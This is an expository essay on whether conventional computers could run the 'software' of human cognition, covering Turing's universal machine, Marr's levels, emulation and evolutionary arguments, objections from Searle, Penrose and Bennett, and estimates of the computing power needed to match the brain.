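# Can Artificial Systems Acquire the Software of Human Cognition?

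## What does it mean to call human cognition software?

Cognition is the set of processes by which people take in and use information, including perceiving, remembering, reasoning, predicting and deciding what to do. To call it software is to claim that these procedures can be described separately from the living tissue that carries them out, and that something other than a brain might therefore carry them out too. Cognitive scientists often summarize this claim by saying that the mind is the software of the brain. The philosopher Ned Block examines what this slogan means in his chapter *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*.

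The idea is older than computers. *Computational Theory of Mind* (Colombo, 2026) traces it to Thomas Hobbes, who speculated in the seventeenth century that thinking breaks down into simple operations that a suitably organised mechanism could perform. Hobbes could not say exactly what such an operation was, nor could anyone else for a long time. In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing gave the account that most researchers now rely on.

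### Algorithms, programs and the universal machine

An algorithm is an explicit, step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. Following it takes no ingenuity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* points out. For example, a child who adds 47 and 38 by the school method first adds 7 and 8, writes down the 5 and carries the 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8. The child will get the answer, 85, even without knowing why the method works. A program is an algorithm written in a form that a machine can execute, and hardware is the machine itself.

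Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, introduced the digital computer by comparing it with a human one, a clerk who calculates according to a book of rules and may not depart from them. The machine's store corresponds to the clerk's paper and rule book. A second part performs single operations, such as adding two numbers, and a control keeps the operations in the right order. Some instructions are conditional. For example, the machine may jump to another instruction if a certain place in the store contains 0, and otherwise carry on. Such instructions allow a short program to repeat a step until some condition holds. Turing compared this to a mother who wants her son to call at the cobbler's every morning until her shoes are ready. She can ask him afresh each day, or she can pin up one notice in the hall, which he obeys daily and takes down when he comes home with the shoes.

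Fourteen years earlier Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, had stripped the clerk down much further. His imaginary machine has a paper tape divided into squares, scans one square at a time, and can be in only a finite number of internal conditions. Its condition and the symbol in front of it settle what it does next. Turing defended this austerity by pointing at the clerk, who can take in only so many symbols at a glance and has only so many distinguishable states of mind, so that any longer calculation must break up into small steps anyway. One of his examples prints 0, 1, 0, 1 for ever, on alternate squares, by four rules:

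- In condition 1, print 0, move one square right and go to condition 2.
- In condition 2, move right and go to condition 3.
- In condition 3, print 1, move right and go to condition 4.
- In condition 4, move right and go back to condition 1.

The four rules are text, and Turing's key step was to put such text on a machine's tape. He showed how to turn any such table of rules into a string of letters or a single whole number (47 digits long for this machine). He then designed the universal machine, whose tape starts with a description of another machine in this form. After the description, the universal machine keeps a running record of what is on the other machine's tape, which square it is scanning, and what condition it is in. On each cycle, the universal machine finds the rule in the description that matches the latest entry in the record, uses that rule to write the next entry, and prints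 a 0 or 1 whenever the other machine would have printed that digit. It can therefore compute whatever the described machine computes without any change to its own rules.

A new task therefore requires new text but no change to the machinery. By the end of 1945, according to the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*, groups in Britain and the United States had set out to build an electronic universal machine. Today's laptops and phones are general-purpose machines of this kind, but their memory is finite, so they can mimic any other machine only until it runs out. They may also be far too slow. The universality result covers only what Turing called discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. He admitted that, strictly speaking, no such machines exist, since everything really moves continuously, though treating a light switch as one does no harm. The mathematics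 of universal machines cannot settle whether treating a brain this way does harm.

### One function, many materials

A clerk can add with pencil and paper, a mechanical calculator with toothed wheels, and a chip with transistors whose voltages stand for 0s and 1s. In the calculator, a wheel that completes a full turn carries by moving the next wheel on one place. All three get 85 when they add 47 and 38. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the idea that different materials can carry out the same function. Block, for example, has described logic gates worked by cats, mice and cheese. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a general-purpose computer planned in the 1830s, was to run on wheels and cards rather than electricity. Turing concluded from this that the use of electricity in both computers and nerves is a superficial likeness.

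Two such different objects run the same procedure if they both implement the same computation. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, holds that a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. For every rule of the form "in this state, with this input, go to that state", being in the first physical state and receiving the input must reliably cause the second. The rules must hold even for inputs the system never receives. A calculator meets this test because other digits would have moved its wheels to other, equally correct positions. The test is stricter than requiring only that an observer can pair the system's states with those of the computation. With a sufficiently contrived pairing, almost anything would meet that weaker requirement, and Searle complained in *Is the Brain a Digital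 Computer?* that a wall would then be running a word processor. For a computation with a thousand components of ten possible values each, Chalmers's test imposes at least 10^1000 conditions, and there is no reason to expect a wall to meet them.

Multiple realisability is not seriously disputed for arithmetic, but it is for minds. Colombo reports that critics doubt whether different physical systems realise the same kinds of mental state, and that some researchers suspect that brain processes that look merely metabolic also perform computations. If these researchers are right, a program that copied the brain would have to copy more of it, which would make the task larger but not different in kind.

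### Marr's three levels

"Apart from the tissue" is still a loose phrase, and the usual way to make it precise comes from the vision scientist David Marr. He separated three levels at which one can explain anything that processes information. The computational level, at the top, states what problem the system solves and why that is the right problem. The algorithmic level gives the procedure and the form in which the system represents its information. The implementation level describes the physical device. Marr's own example was a cash register. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* lays out its three levels as the theory of addition, the method of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying, and the wires and transistors. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) complained that researchers became so entranced by mechanisms that they wrongly thought they understood them well enough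 to build machines. He argued that studying feathers alone will not explain flight because one has to understand aerodynamics first.

Choosing how to get to work is a less tidy problem than addition. Suppose a commuter must be at work by nine, and the timetable lists a bus at 8:10. Over the last twenty mornings, the bus came on time twelve times, ten minutes late six times, and not at all twice. A train also leaves at 8:35 from a station ten minutes' walk away.

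At the top level, the problem is to choose when to leave home, how long to wait and what to do instead, so as to arrive by nine almost every day without wasting much time. At the algorithmic level, there are different ways to solve this problem. One is to keep a tally of past mornings, update it daily and compare the options. Another is to do whatever the neighbour does. A third is to ignore the bus and always take the train, which is reliable but may waste time. The device that keeps the tally could be brain cells, a phone, or a pencil and a notebook.

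The software of cognition is what the upper two levels describe. A machine can therefore match a person loosely, by solving the same problem with its own procedure, or more tightly, by using the human procedure as well. The looser match is enough for a machine to have a capacity. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people, explicitly takes this position. It lists ten cognitive faculties, including perception, learning and reasoning, and defines them by what a system can accomplish, leaving open how it does so.

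### Five capacities at a bus stop

That morning, the commuter also uses the five capacities that matter most for dealing with an uncertain world. One is *pattern recognition*, which is sorting what we sense into kinds despite variation. For example, the commuter recognises a grey shape two hundred metres away in the rain as a bus, not a lorry.

*Predictive modelling* is using an internal model of a situation to work out what will happen next, including what would follow from different actions. Before setting out, the commuter can estimate a 90 per cent chance that a bus will come, because one came on 18 of 20 mornings. At 8:12, with no bus in sight, the commuter can set aside the twelve mornings when it was on time. The bus came on six of the remaining eight, so its absence so far has lowered the chance to 75 per cent.

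*Adaptation* is improvement in an unfamiliar situation through experience of it, without anyone redesigning the system. A commuter new to the city trusts the bus timetable at first, then learns how reliable it is. *Goal pursuit* is adjusting one's actions as circumstances change in order to reach the same result, as when the commuter finds the usual street closed and goes round the block. *Contingency planning* is working out beforehand what to do in each of several possible cases, such as deciding to walk to the station if the bus has not come by 8:21.

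These capacities are easy to confuse because they work together in a person, but simple devices have some of them without the rest. A camera that reads number plates recognises patterns but doesn't predict anything. A printed timetable contains predictions that never improve. Even a thermostat pursues a goal in a minimal sense, by switching the heating on and off to reach a set temperature.

Goal pursuit and adaptation both show up as changed behaviour, but only adaptation changes what the commuter does the next morning. A commuter who only pursues the goal will walk into the closed street again and go round again, while one who has adapted will set off by the other route. Contingency planning differs from goal pursuit in when the thinking happens. The commuter decided to go round the block after finding the street closed, but made the rule about 8:21 before anything went wrong, and to do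 that had to imagine a morning when no bus came.

### The weak and the strong claim

The view that the mind is a computing system is called the computational theory of mind. Colombo describes it as the main paradigm in cognitive science, though a contentious one, and as a cluster of positions with a shared insight. This section groups those positions into a weak and a strong form. The weak form holds that some program, on some computer, would reproduce what human minds do. The strong form holds that cognition literally is computation, so a system that runs the right program thereby has a mind. This does not imply that brains are programmable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, most Turing machines are not programmable either, and a system can carry out one fixed computation without being able to load another.

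Searle, the best-known critic of the strong form, argues that manipulating symbols does not by itself give them meaning. Yet he thinks it obvious that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain, just as it can simulate the weather. Hubert Dreyfus went further and objected to the weak form, arguing that some human abilities could never be computed.

Asking whether artificial systems can acquire human capacities requires only the weak form of the claim. The five capacities work by producing information and choices. If a program simulates someone working out when to give up on the bus, it produces a time that a person or a robot can act on. A simulated storm, by contrast, gets nobody wet, which is the standard reason for doubting that a simulated mind would be a real one. Whether the program understood or experienced anything is a separate question, and only those who want to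 answer yes on grounds of computation alone need the strong form.

### Possible, known how, already done

Discussions of machine intelligence often conflate three questions: whether a capacity is possible in software, whether anyone knows how to produce it, and whether today's systems have it. Turing distinguished the first from the third when he said he was asking whether there are imaginable computers that would do well in his imitation game, not whether the computers of 1950 would. In the game, a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation.

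The answers to the three questions only partly constrain one another. A working system would settle all three, but a failed test settles only the last, and an argument that something is possible doesn't show how to build it. In Turing's judgement, Babbage had all the essential ideas of the digital computer, but he never finished his machine. A survey of the world's engines in 1840 would have found no general-purpose computer, but it would have been wrong to conclude that one was impossible.

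People can also know a method that produces a capacity without understanding the result. Turing wanted his definition of a machine to include working machines whose engineers built them by largely experimental means and cannot satisfactorily describe how they operate. Much of current AI fits this description. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the process of fitting these weights to data. A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to follow instructions and reason. An agent is a system that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and acts to complete a task. Many current agents consist of a language model and a harness, the program around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and passes its actions to the environment.

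The harness makes it harder to say what present systems can do. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because people will use it in that form. They concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on what surrounds it, which is awkward, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. A language model given only the printed timetable can do little more than repeat 8:10. The same model in a harness that supplies the live position of every bus might get the commuter to work each morning, even though its weights are unchanged.

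## Why think that a conventional computer could run it?

People who think that an ordinary computer could have all five of the commuter's capacities usually rely on one of three arguments. The oldest starts from Turing's universal machine. The second is that we might copy the brain's workings in a simulation. The third is that evolution produced intelligence without anyone understanding it, so engineers should be able to produce it too. All three arguments concern only what is possible, and each depends on a premise that is hard to defend.

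### From the universal machine to the brain

The argument from universality has two premises:

1. A universal machine can compute whatever any Turing machine can compute.
2. Some Turing machine can compute what the brain does, that is, the outputs it would give for any inputs.

If both premises are true, a universal machine can compute what the brain does, and so can an ordinary computer with enough memory and time. Turing proved the premise about universal machines. Writers often support the premise about the brain with the Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church put forward independently in 1936. The thesis is that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could work out by an effective method, that is, by following an algorithm with pencil and paper.

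Nobody can prove the thesis, because "effective method" is an informal idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* reports that Turing thought the similar phrase "systematic method" was about as exact as "vegetable". But the evidence for the thesis is strong. Nobody has found a counterexample, and mathematicians who tried to define "effective method" exactly, in quite different ways, all arrived at the same set of functions.

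But the Church–Turing thesis concerns what a person can calculate by rote, and brains do much more than that. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, examines attempts to infer from the thesis that a Turing machine can simulate the mind, a mistake that the philosopher Jack Copeland named the Church–Turing fallacy. Paul and Patricia Churchland, for example, wrote in 1990 that a standard computer with the right program, enough memory and enough time could compute any rule-governed function from inputs to outputs. This is false. One counterexample is the function that gives 1 for every program that eventually stops and 0 for every program that runs forever. Its rule is clear, yet no Turing machine can compute it for all programs. Most functions cannot be computed by any computer, because all possible programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and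 so on, but no such list, even an infinite one, could include every function.

Extending the argument to brains requires a claim about physical systems. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) proposed as a principle of physics that some universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. By perfect simulation he meant that, with a suitable program, no experiment on the computer's inputs and outputs could distinguish it from the original system. Where the outputs are partly random, the probabilities have to match. Deutsch regarded the principle as empirical, like the conservation of energy. No single observation could refute it, but a well-tested theory that contradicted it would.

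We can imagine physics that would let a machine compute what no Turing machine can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an accelerating Turing machine, which takes one moment over its first step and half as long over each step as over the one before. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2, the machine completes infinitely many steps in two moments. To find out whether a program ever stops, it writes 0 on a reserved square, runs the program, and changes the 0 to 1 if the program stops. After two moments the square holds the right answer. No known device works like this, but whether anything of the kind is physically possible is an open question. Piccinini sees little reason to expect it in nervous tissue, because designs for such machines rely on exotic resources, such as peculiar kinds of spacetime, that are unlikely to be available to a small piece of a brain.

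Deutsch pointed out that conventional computers do not satisfy his principle exactly. Classical physics describes systems by continuous quantities, such as voltage, which can vary by arbitrarily small amounts. A digital computer's inputs are discrete, so it can only approximate a continuous system. To satisfy the principle, Deutsch proposed a universal quantum computer, which in 1985 existed only in theory. Even if quantum effects turn out to matter for thinking, they would not rule out simulating the brain on a conventional computer. Deutsch found that his machine computes exactly the same functions on whole numbers as Turing's, and that its advantage is speed on certain tasks. A conventional computer can calculate a quantum computer's output probabilities by ordinary arithmetic, though often far too slowly to be useful.

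So the step from physics to brains depends on approximation, and Piccinini sees several difficulties with that. A random process has no single future for a program to compute. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow exponentially, so any simulation soon departs from the original. We also need a standard for how close an approximation must be, because anything can be approximated if the approximation is allowed to be bad enough.

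The standard for emulating cognitive capacities is fairly lenient. An emulation simulates a system's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour, so an emulated commuter need not do what the real one does on a particular Tuesday. Brains are noisy, and the real commuter might have waited another minute if a few ions had been elsewhere. A simulation that uses random numbers, and gives up on the bus at 8:21 on most mornings and 8:22 on a few, has the commuter's skill even if its internal states diverge from the commuter's within seconds. Similarly, a weather model can keep producing realistic storms after it has diverged from the actual storm.

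The argument would fail if some process that matters to human behaviour could not be closely approximated by any computation, however fine its steps. Piccinini criticises the argument from universality, but he knows of no evidence that human memory, for instance, involves an uncomputable function. This support is empirical, and future findings in neuroscience could undermine it.

### Copying a brain

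Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues from the brain directly:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.

He concludes that within centuries there will be AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average human, unless something prevents us from using our capacities, such as a disaster or a decision not to go ahead. He defines a machine as a complex system of parts that obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ of the body appears to be a machine in this sense, and he sees no reason to think the brain is an exception.

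He thinks we could emulate it mainly because a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes. This is an approximate form of the physical Church-Turing thesis, so the emulation argument is no more certain than the physics behind it. Unlike the argument from universality, however, it does not require the brain to be a computer. Piccinini contrasts digital computers with stomachs, which do their work without computing anything. Scientists routinely simulate systems that do not compute, either by solving their equations numerically in small steps or by dividing them into cells and updating each cell according to the state of its neighbours. If the brain turned out to be more like a stomach than a digital computer, the strong claim that thinking is computation would be false, but the emulation argument would be unaffected.

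### Is the brain a machine that a computer can match?

Descartes held that something nonphysical intervenes in the brain's workings, which would mean that the brain is not a machine. Chalmers takes this idea more seriously than most. He has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, but he finds little evidence that nonphysical processes affect behaviour in a way that no emulation could reproduce. He does not regard the question as settled.

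The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem of Kurt Gödel's shows that human minds surpass every machine. Gödel had proved in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true sentences of arithmetic unproved. For any such set of rules, one can construct a sentence that amounts to "these rules do not prove this sentence". Consistent rules cannot prove it, so it is true. A program that proves theorems is equivalent to a set of rules. Lucas reasoned that, whatever program someone offers as a model of his mind, he can see the truth of a sentence that the program cannot prove, so the program is not a model of his mind.

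The usual reply is that Lucas can see this only if he knows that the rules are consistent. He might know that about a short list of rules, but he would have no way of telling with a program as long and tangled as an emulation of his own brain. Since people contradict themselves, that program might well be inconsistent. Turing had made the related point in 1950 that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of the limits that apply to machines. Even if mathematicians had a power that no program could match, it would take another argument to show that people use it for everyday tasks such as predicting buses.

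The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose took up the Gödelian argument and added a theory of where the mind's extra power comes from. He holds that the brain is a physical mechanism but relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that, if so, engineers could build artificial systems that exploit the same processes. Artificial intelligence would then still be possible, but a conventional computer could never run the software of human cognition. Under quantum theory as Deutsch used it, a quantum computer can't compute any function that a conventional computer can't, so Penrose needs processes of a kind that nobody has yet observed.

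The computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord has made the same objection in terms of classes of machine, placing people in a class above Turing machines and confining AI to the Turing machines' class. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answers that there is little reason to place people in the higher class. He adds that the lower class allows for wide differences in intelligence, since if people belong there, it already contains mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein.

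Hubert Dreyfus raised a different objection in 1972, arguing that human skill is not a matter of following rules. A commuter who recognises a grey shape in the rain as a bus does not consult a definition of buses and could not give one. This was a serious criticism of the AI of that time, in which programmers mostly wrote down explicit symbols and rules. But Chalmers points out that Dreyfus could still allow the brain to be another kind of mechanism, such as a network of simple units that manipulates no symbols. Conventional computers run such networks using rules for multiplying and adding numbers, with no rules about buses. Dreyfus's objection therefore gives little reason to doubt that a conventional computer could run the software of human cognition.

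Arkady Plotnitsky, a scholar in cultural studies, suggests that the brain may be too complex for us to emulate soon. Chalmers replies that by 2100 we will more than likely be able to simulate individual cells well, along with their connections and how these change. He allows another century for anything else in the neurons or the brain's overall layout that matters to intelligent behaviour, and one more for the body and its surroundings. He admits that these estimates are not scientific, but adding a few centuries to them would not affect the claim that emulation is possible.

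### The right behaviour without a mind

John Searle and Ned Block are willing to suppose that the emulation works, but they deny that the result would have a mind. In Searle's 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to assemble answers so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. He understands none of it, and Searle held that a computer running a program understands no more than he does. In 1981, Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and replies by looking up what comes next. It would converse as well as a person without ever working anything out.

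Chalmers sets these objections aside by stipulating that, for his argument, intelligence means behaviour and dispositions to behave. He believes that a system that copied our internal computational structure would also have the rest of a mind, but the emulation argument does not depend on this. The stipulation is reasonable here, since the question is whether machines can do certain things, but it does not resolve doubts about whether they would really understand.

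Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a table, suggests that behaviour might be poor evidence even of a capacity. This is less of a problem for machines that we could actually build, because the table would need too many entries. If each turn of a conversation allows a thousand sensible remarks, there are 10^120 conversations of forty turns, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Any machine we could build that held up its end of long, unrehearsed conversations would have to use a method that takes less storage than looking up the answers.

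### When a simulation is the real thing

A computer simulating arithmetic produces real answers, so the slogan that a simulated storm gets nobody wet does not hold for everything that can be simulated. Searle (2002) observes that when he and a computer both do long division, they carry out the same algorithm, although he does it consciously and the computer does not.

Deutsch's account of simulation helps to explain the difference. A computer matches another system only under a labelling that pairs the computer's states with the system's. A storm's output is litres of water, but the labelling pairs these with numbers in the computer's memory, so the simulation produces no water. A quotient loses nothing when it is represented this way, because it is already a number. We can therefore ask of each capacity whether it keeps what matters about it when numbers represent its output.

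A program that simulates pattern recognition does recognize patterns, because the capacity consists in sorting things correctly. If a program simulates a commuter looking down the road and receives its images from a real camera, it sorts real vehicles into buses and lorries. Simulated contingency planning is also real planning, because it produces a plan, and "walk to the station if the bus has not come by 8:21" is the same plan whoever or whatever devised it.

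Predictive modelling is useful only if it is fast enough. A 75 per cent chance is the same figure on any hardware, but it has to be ready before the bus is due. An emulation that took a year to simulate one minute of thought would predict buses accurately but too late. Turing's theory of what machines can compute does not cover speed, so a machine might compute the commuter's every thought and still lack the capacity for predictive modelling in any useful sense.

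What a system adapts to depends on where its experience comes from. If a simulated commuter keeps a tally of real mornings and makes better choices as a result, it has adapted to the real bus. It can also adapt to mornings invented by a programmer, but then the benefit at the real bus stop depends on how lifelike those mornings were.

Goal pursuit is the capacity most like the storm, because it means bringing about a result in the world. A simulated commuter who detours around a simulated closed street reaches only a simulated office. Connecting the program to something that acts in the world solves this problem. A simulated thermostat wired to a real boiler heats a real house, and a simulated commuter controlling a robot's legs would get the robot to the office. Some people would also require that something be at stake for the system itself, as survival is for an animal. A simulation might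 reproduce everything an animal does and still not meet that requirement.

The slogan is thus right about digestion and weather. It may also be right about consciousness, if experience is more like wetness, which a simulation doesn't produce, than like a quotient, which it does. But it is wrong about the five capacities, as long as the machine is fast enough and has real inputs and outputs.

### The body that interprets the program

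A more recent objection concerns those connections to the world. In *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) rejects the idea of AI as a software mind and calls it computational dualism. Descartes thought that the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain, mediates between mind and body. Bennett thinks AI researchers have replaced the gland with a Turing machine.

Bennett, a researcher at the Australian National University, writes the point as a chain of functions. The software is f₁. The hardware, f₂, turns software into behaviour. The environment, f₃, which includes the people in it, turns behaviour into 1 for success or 0 for failure. The result is f₃(f₂(f₁)), so changing f₂ or f₃ can change the result even if the software stays the same. Suppose a program calculates that the commuter's robot should leave for the station at 8:21 and outputs 501, the number of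 minutes since midnight. A robot that reads 501 as minutes leaves on time, but one that reads it as seconds leaves shortly after 12:08 a.m. Bennett concludes that claims about success based on the software alone are pointless. He reports an extreme case involving Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formal measure of intelligence, which rates how well a program achieves goals across many environments. The measure depends on a choice of universal Turing machine, and for any program, some choice gives it the best possible score.

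This is a good objection to the last step of the argument from universality. Even if a program computes the same function as a brain, it does not follow that the program can catch a bus by itself. The objection is much weaker against the emulation argument, which allows us to specify the rest of the system as well. Chalmers answered earlier critics, who thought that AI would leave out embodiment and culture, by noting that engineers can put the AI in a robotic body among other intelligent systems. They can also simulate the brain's physical and cultural surroundings along with the brain, though this would take more resources. Once f₂ and f₃ are fixed, only the choice of f₁ can change the outcome. Bennett also thinks general intelligence in machines is possible, and expects it to come from a combination of existing methods.

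Bennett also raises the possibility that living things compute differently from machines. He traces most AI to two tools, search and approximation. Search builds a solution within given rules, as when a route planner tries one combination of turns after another. Approximation adjusts the numbers in a model until its outputs roughly match a set of examples. Groups of living cells organise themselves as they grow and regenerate, which Bennett finds hard to fit neatly under either tool. He may well be right that living things compute differently, but systems that use different methods may still be able to achieve the same things. He classes the cells as a hybrid of the two tools, along with AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go and runs on ordinary chips.

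A stronger case for a difference in kind rests on continuity, but it would succeed only if brains used unlimited precision, which noise makes very unlikely. As Piccinini notes, theoretical neuroscientists describe neural mechanisms with continuous quantities, which gives a neuron uncountably many possible states, while a digital computer has a finite number. The additional states matter only if the rest of the brain can respond to them. A neuron that receives a noisy signal cannot react reliably to differences much smaller than the noise, and a computer can represent differences too small for the neuron to react to reliably.

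### What evolution tells us about difficulty

The evolutionary argument does not require anyone to copy a brain. In its more careful version, Chalmers states it as follows:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did so, we can produce AI before long.

The second premise rests on evolution's lack of foresight. If a process that blindly varies organisms and keeps the survivors could arrive at intelligence, people who can think ahead should arrive at it much faster. But evolution worked in living tissue, so this argument alone cannot show that intelligence would run on a conventional computer. It supplements the emulation argument with evidence that intelligence is not extremely hard to find, since a blind search found it.

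Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, show that this last inference is unsafe. They compare two hypotheses. On the first, small improvements lead smoothly from simple nervous systems to human intelligence, and most planets with life produce it. On the second, human intelligence takes so much luck that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces it. On either hypothesis, everyone who can ask how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Because of it, we can infer little about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve from the fact that it evolved here.

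How little it tells us depends on an unsettled question in probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss in which God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You know this, and you find that your room is among the first ten. According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly selected from the people who exist. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms on heads and had a 1 in 100 chance of it on tails, so the probability of heads is now 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses on which more people exist. That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you look at the room number, which exactly cancels the evidence from the number and leaves heads and tails equally likely.

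The self-indication assumption favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily by a factor of 10^1000, because that many times more planets would have people like us on them, and no fossil evidence could outweigh such a factor. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the assumption. But it is hard to rely on an assumption that settles a biological question before anyone has examined the biological evidence, and Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some may find this objectionable. Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that we evolved favours neither easy nor hard evolution of intelligence, so one has to look for evidence that the selection effect could not have produced.

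Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, is evidence of that kind. The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved once, among our own ancestors, so it does not account for intelligence in animals such as octopuses. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, with no prior training. Elephants, which separated from us about 100 million years ago, also use tools. This evidence suggests that a nervous system like a worm's can evolve into one like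 a crow's without extraordinary luck.

The evidence doesn't show how hard it was for neurons to evolve, or for human-level intelligence to evolve from the level of other animals. Octopuses, crows and people all inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and neurons evolved only once, so their origin could have been a freak event. No other living species has reached the human level, perhaps because our ancestors occupied the niche first and drove their nearest rivals to extinction, or perhaps because the last step is hard. A crow's brain may also work in a way that could never have developed into anything like ours, much as a chess program cannot develop into a general reasoner. In a set of slides, Shulman lists three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence may evolve easily too, it may be a hard step from the level of chimps, crows and octopuses, or the shared ancestor may have happened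 to have a brain design that was unusually easy to extend.

The timing of evolution is another clue to how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an analogy from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick a series of locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. Among the successes, the hard locks all seem to take about the same time, however hard they are, and the time left at the end is about as long as each hard lock took. Earth probably had around a billion habitable years left when people appeared, out of more than five billion. If a successful planet has to pass a series of very improbable steps, this much spare time suggests that there were only a few. With seven, only about a fifth of successful planets would have produced intelligence as early as ours did. Under the same model, it is very unlikely that more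 than one such step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

That is reassuring about the number of hard steps, but not about how hard each was. In the analogy, a lock that would take a million years on average looks just like one that would take ten hours. So the timing is consistent with a single, extremely unlikely step between apes and people. Together, convergence and timing make it less likely that intelligence is extremely hard for evolution to find, but they don't rule it out. After reading Shulman and Bostrom, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rested his case mainly on emulation. That seems right, because even if human intelligence was an extremely unlikely accident, there are now some eight billion brains to study.

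### No method, date or price

The emulation argument gives good reason to think that a conventional computer could have the five capacities. Anyone who denies this has to say which process in the brain a computation could not approximate. The argument would have been nearly as strong in 1950, when nobody could have built such a system. Chalmers lists four ways in which AI might come about: brain emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming, in which people write the whole program themselves. His premises do not favour any one of them. He separately doubted that direct programming would be the successful route, and he warned against too much optimism about any of the four because every approach so far had proved surprisingly difficult. A proof that a computer could not learn human cognition from data in any reasonable time would rule out machine learning, but it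 would not show that a computer could not have the capacities.

A reader could also accept every step of Chalmers's argument and expect human-level AI much earlier or much later than he did. In 2010 he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. He thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms and that nobody had come close to finding them.

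The arguments also put no limit on how much computing power would be needed. Simulating a brain particle by particle would satisfy the emulation argument, and so would a program that needed far less computation because it kept only what matters to behaviour. Depending on which of these we would need, the computer might have to be the size of a desk or larger than anything people could ever build.

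## How much computing power would it need?

Engineers measure a computer's arithmetic speed in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) it performs each second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would require between 10^15 and 10^30 FLOP/s. The range is wide because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation would have to include.

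In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) instead asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task as well as a brain does, given the right software. That software need not copy the brain. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only known bridge across the river contains 100,000 bricks. We can be confident that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

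### Counting the brain's signals

Carlsmith considers four methods and puts most weight on the one he calls mechanistic. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he reasons that a process inside a brain cell can affect behaviour only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets the signals right can leave out most of the cell's chemistry. Neurons signal mainly by spikes, brief electrical impulses that travel to junctions called synapses, where they make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The sum goes as follows:

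- The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
- Each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes reach synapses every second.
- Modelling the effect of each arrival takes 1 to 100 FLOP, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Adding a synapse's strength to a running total for the receiving neuron takes only one FLOP. The model also has to compute whether each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which for 10^11 neurons again comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The upper figure would cover the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which track the electric currents through a cell's membrane. He expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary.

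The sum leaves out learning, which changes the synapses, and signals other than spikes, such as slower chemical ones. Carlsmith guesses that neither would raise the total much, because learning involves slower processes than firing does, and the other signals are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes. But he admits that learning is a significant source of uncertainty.

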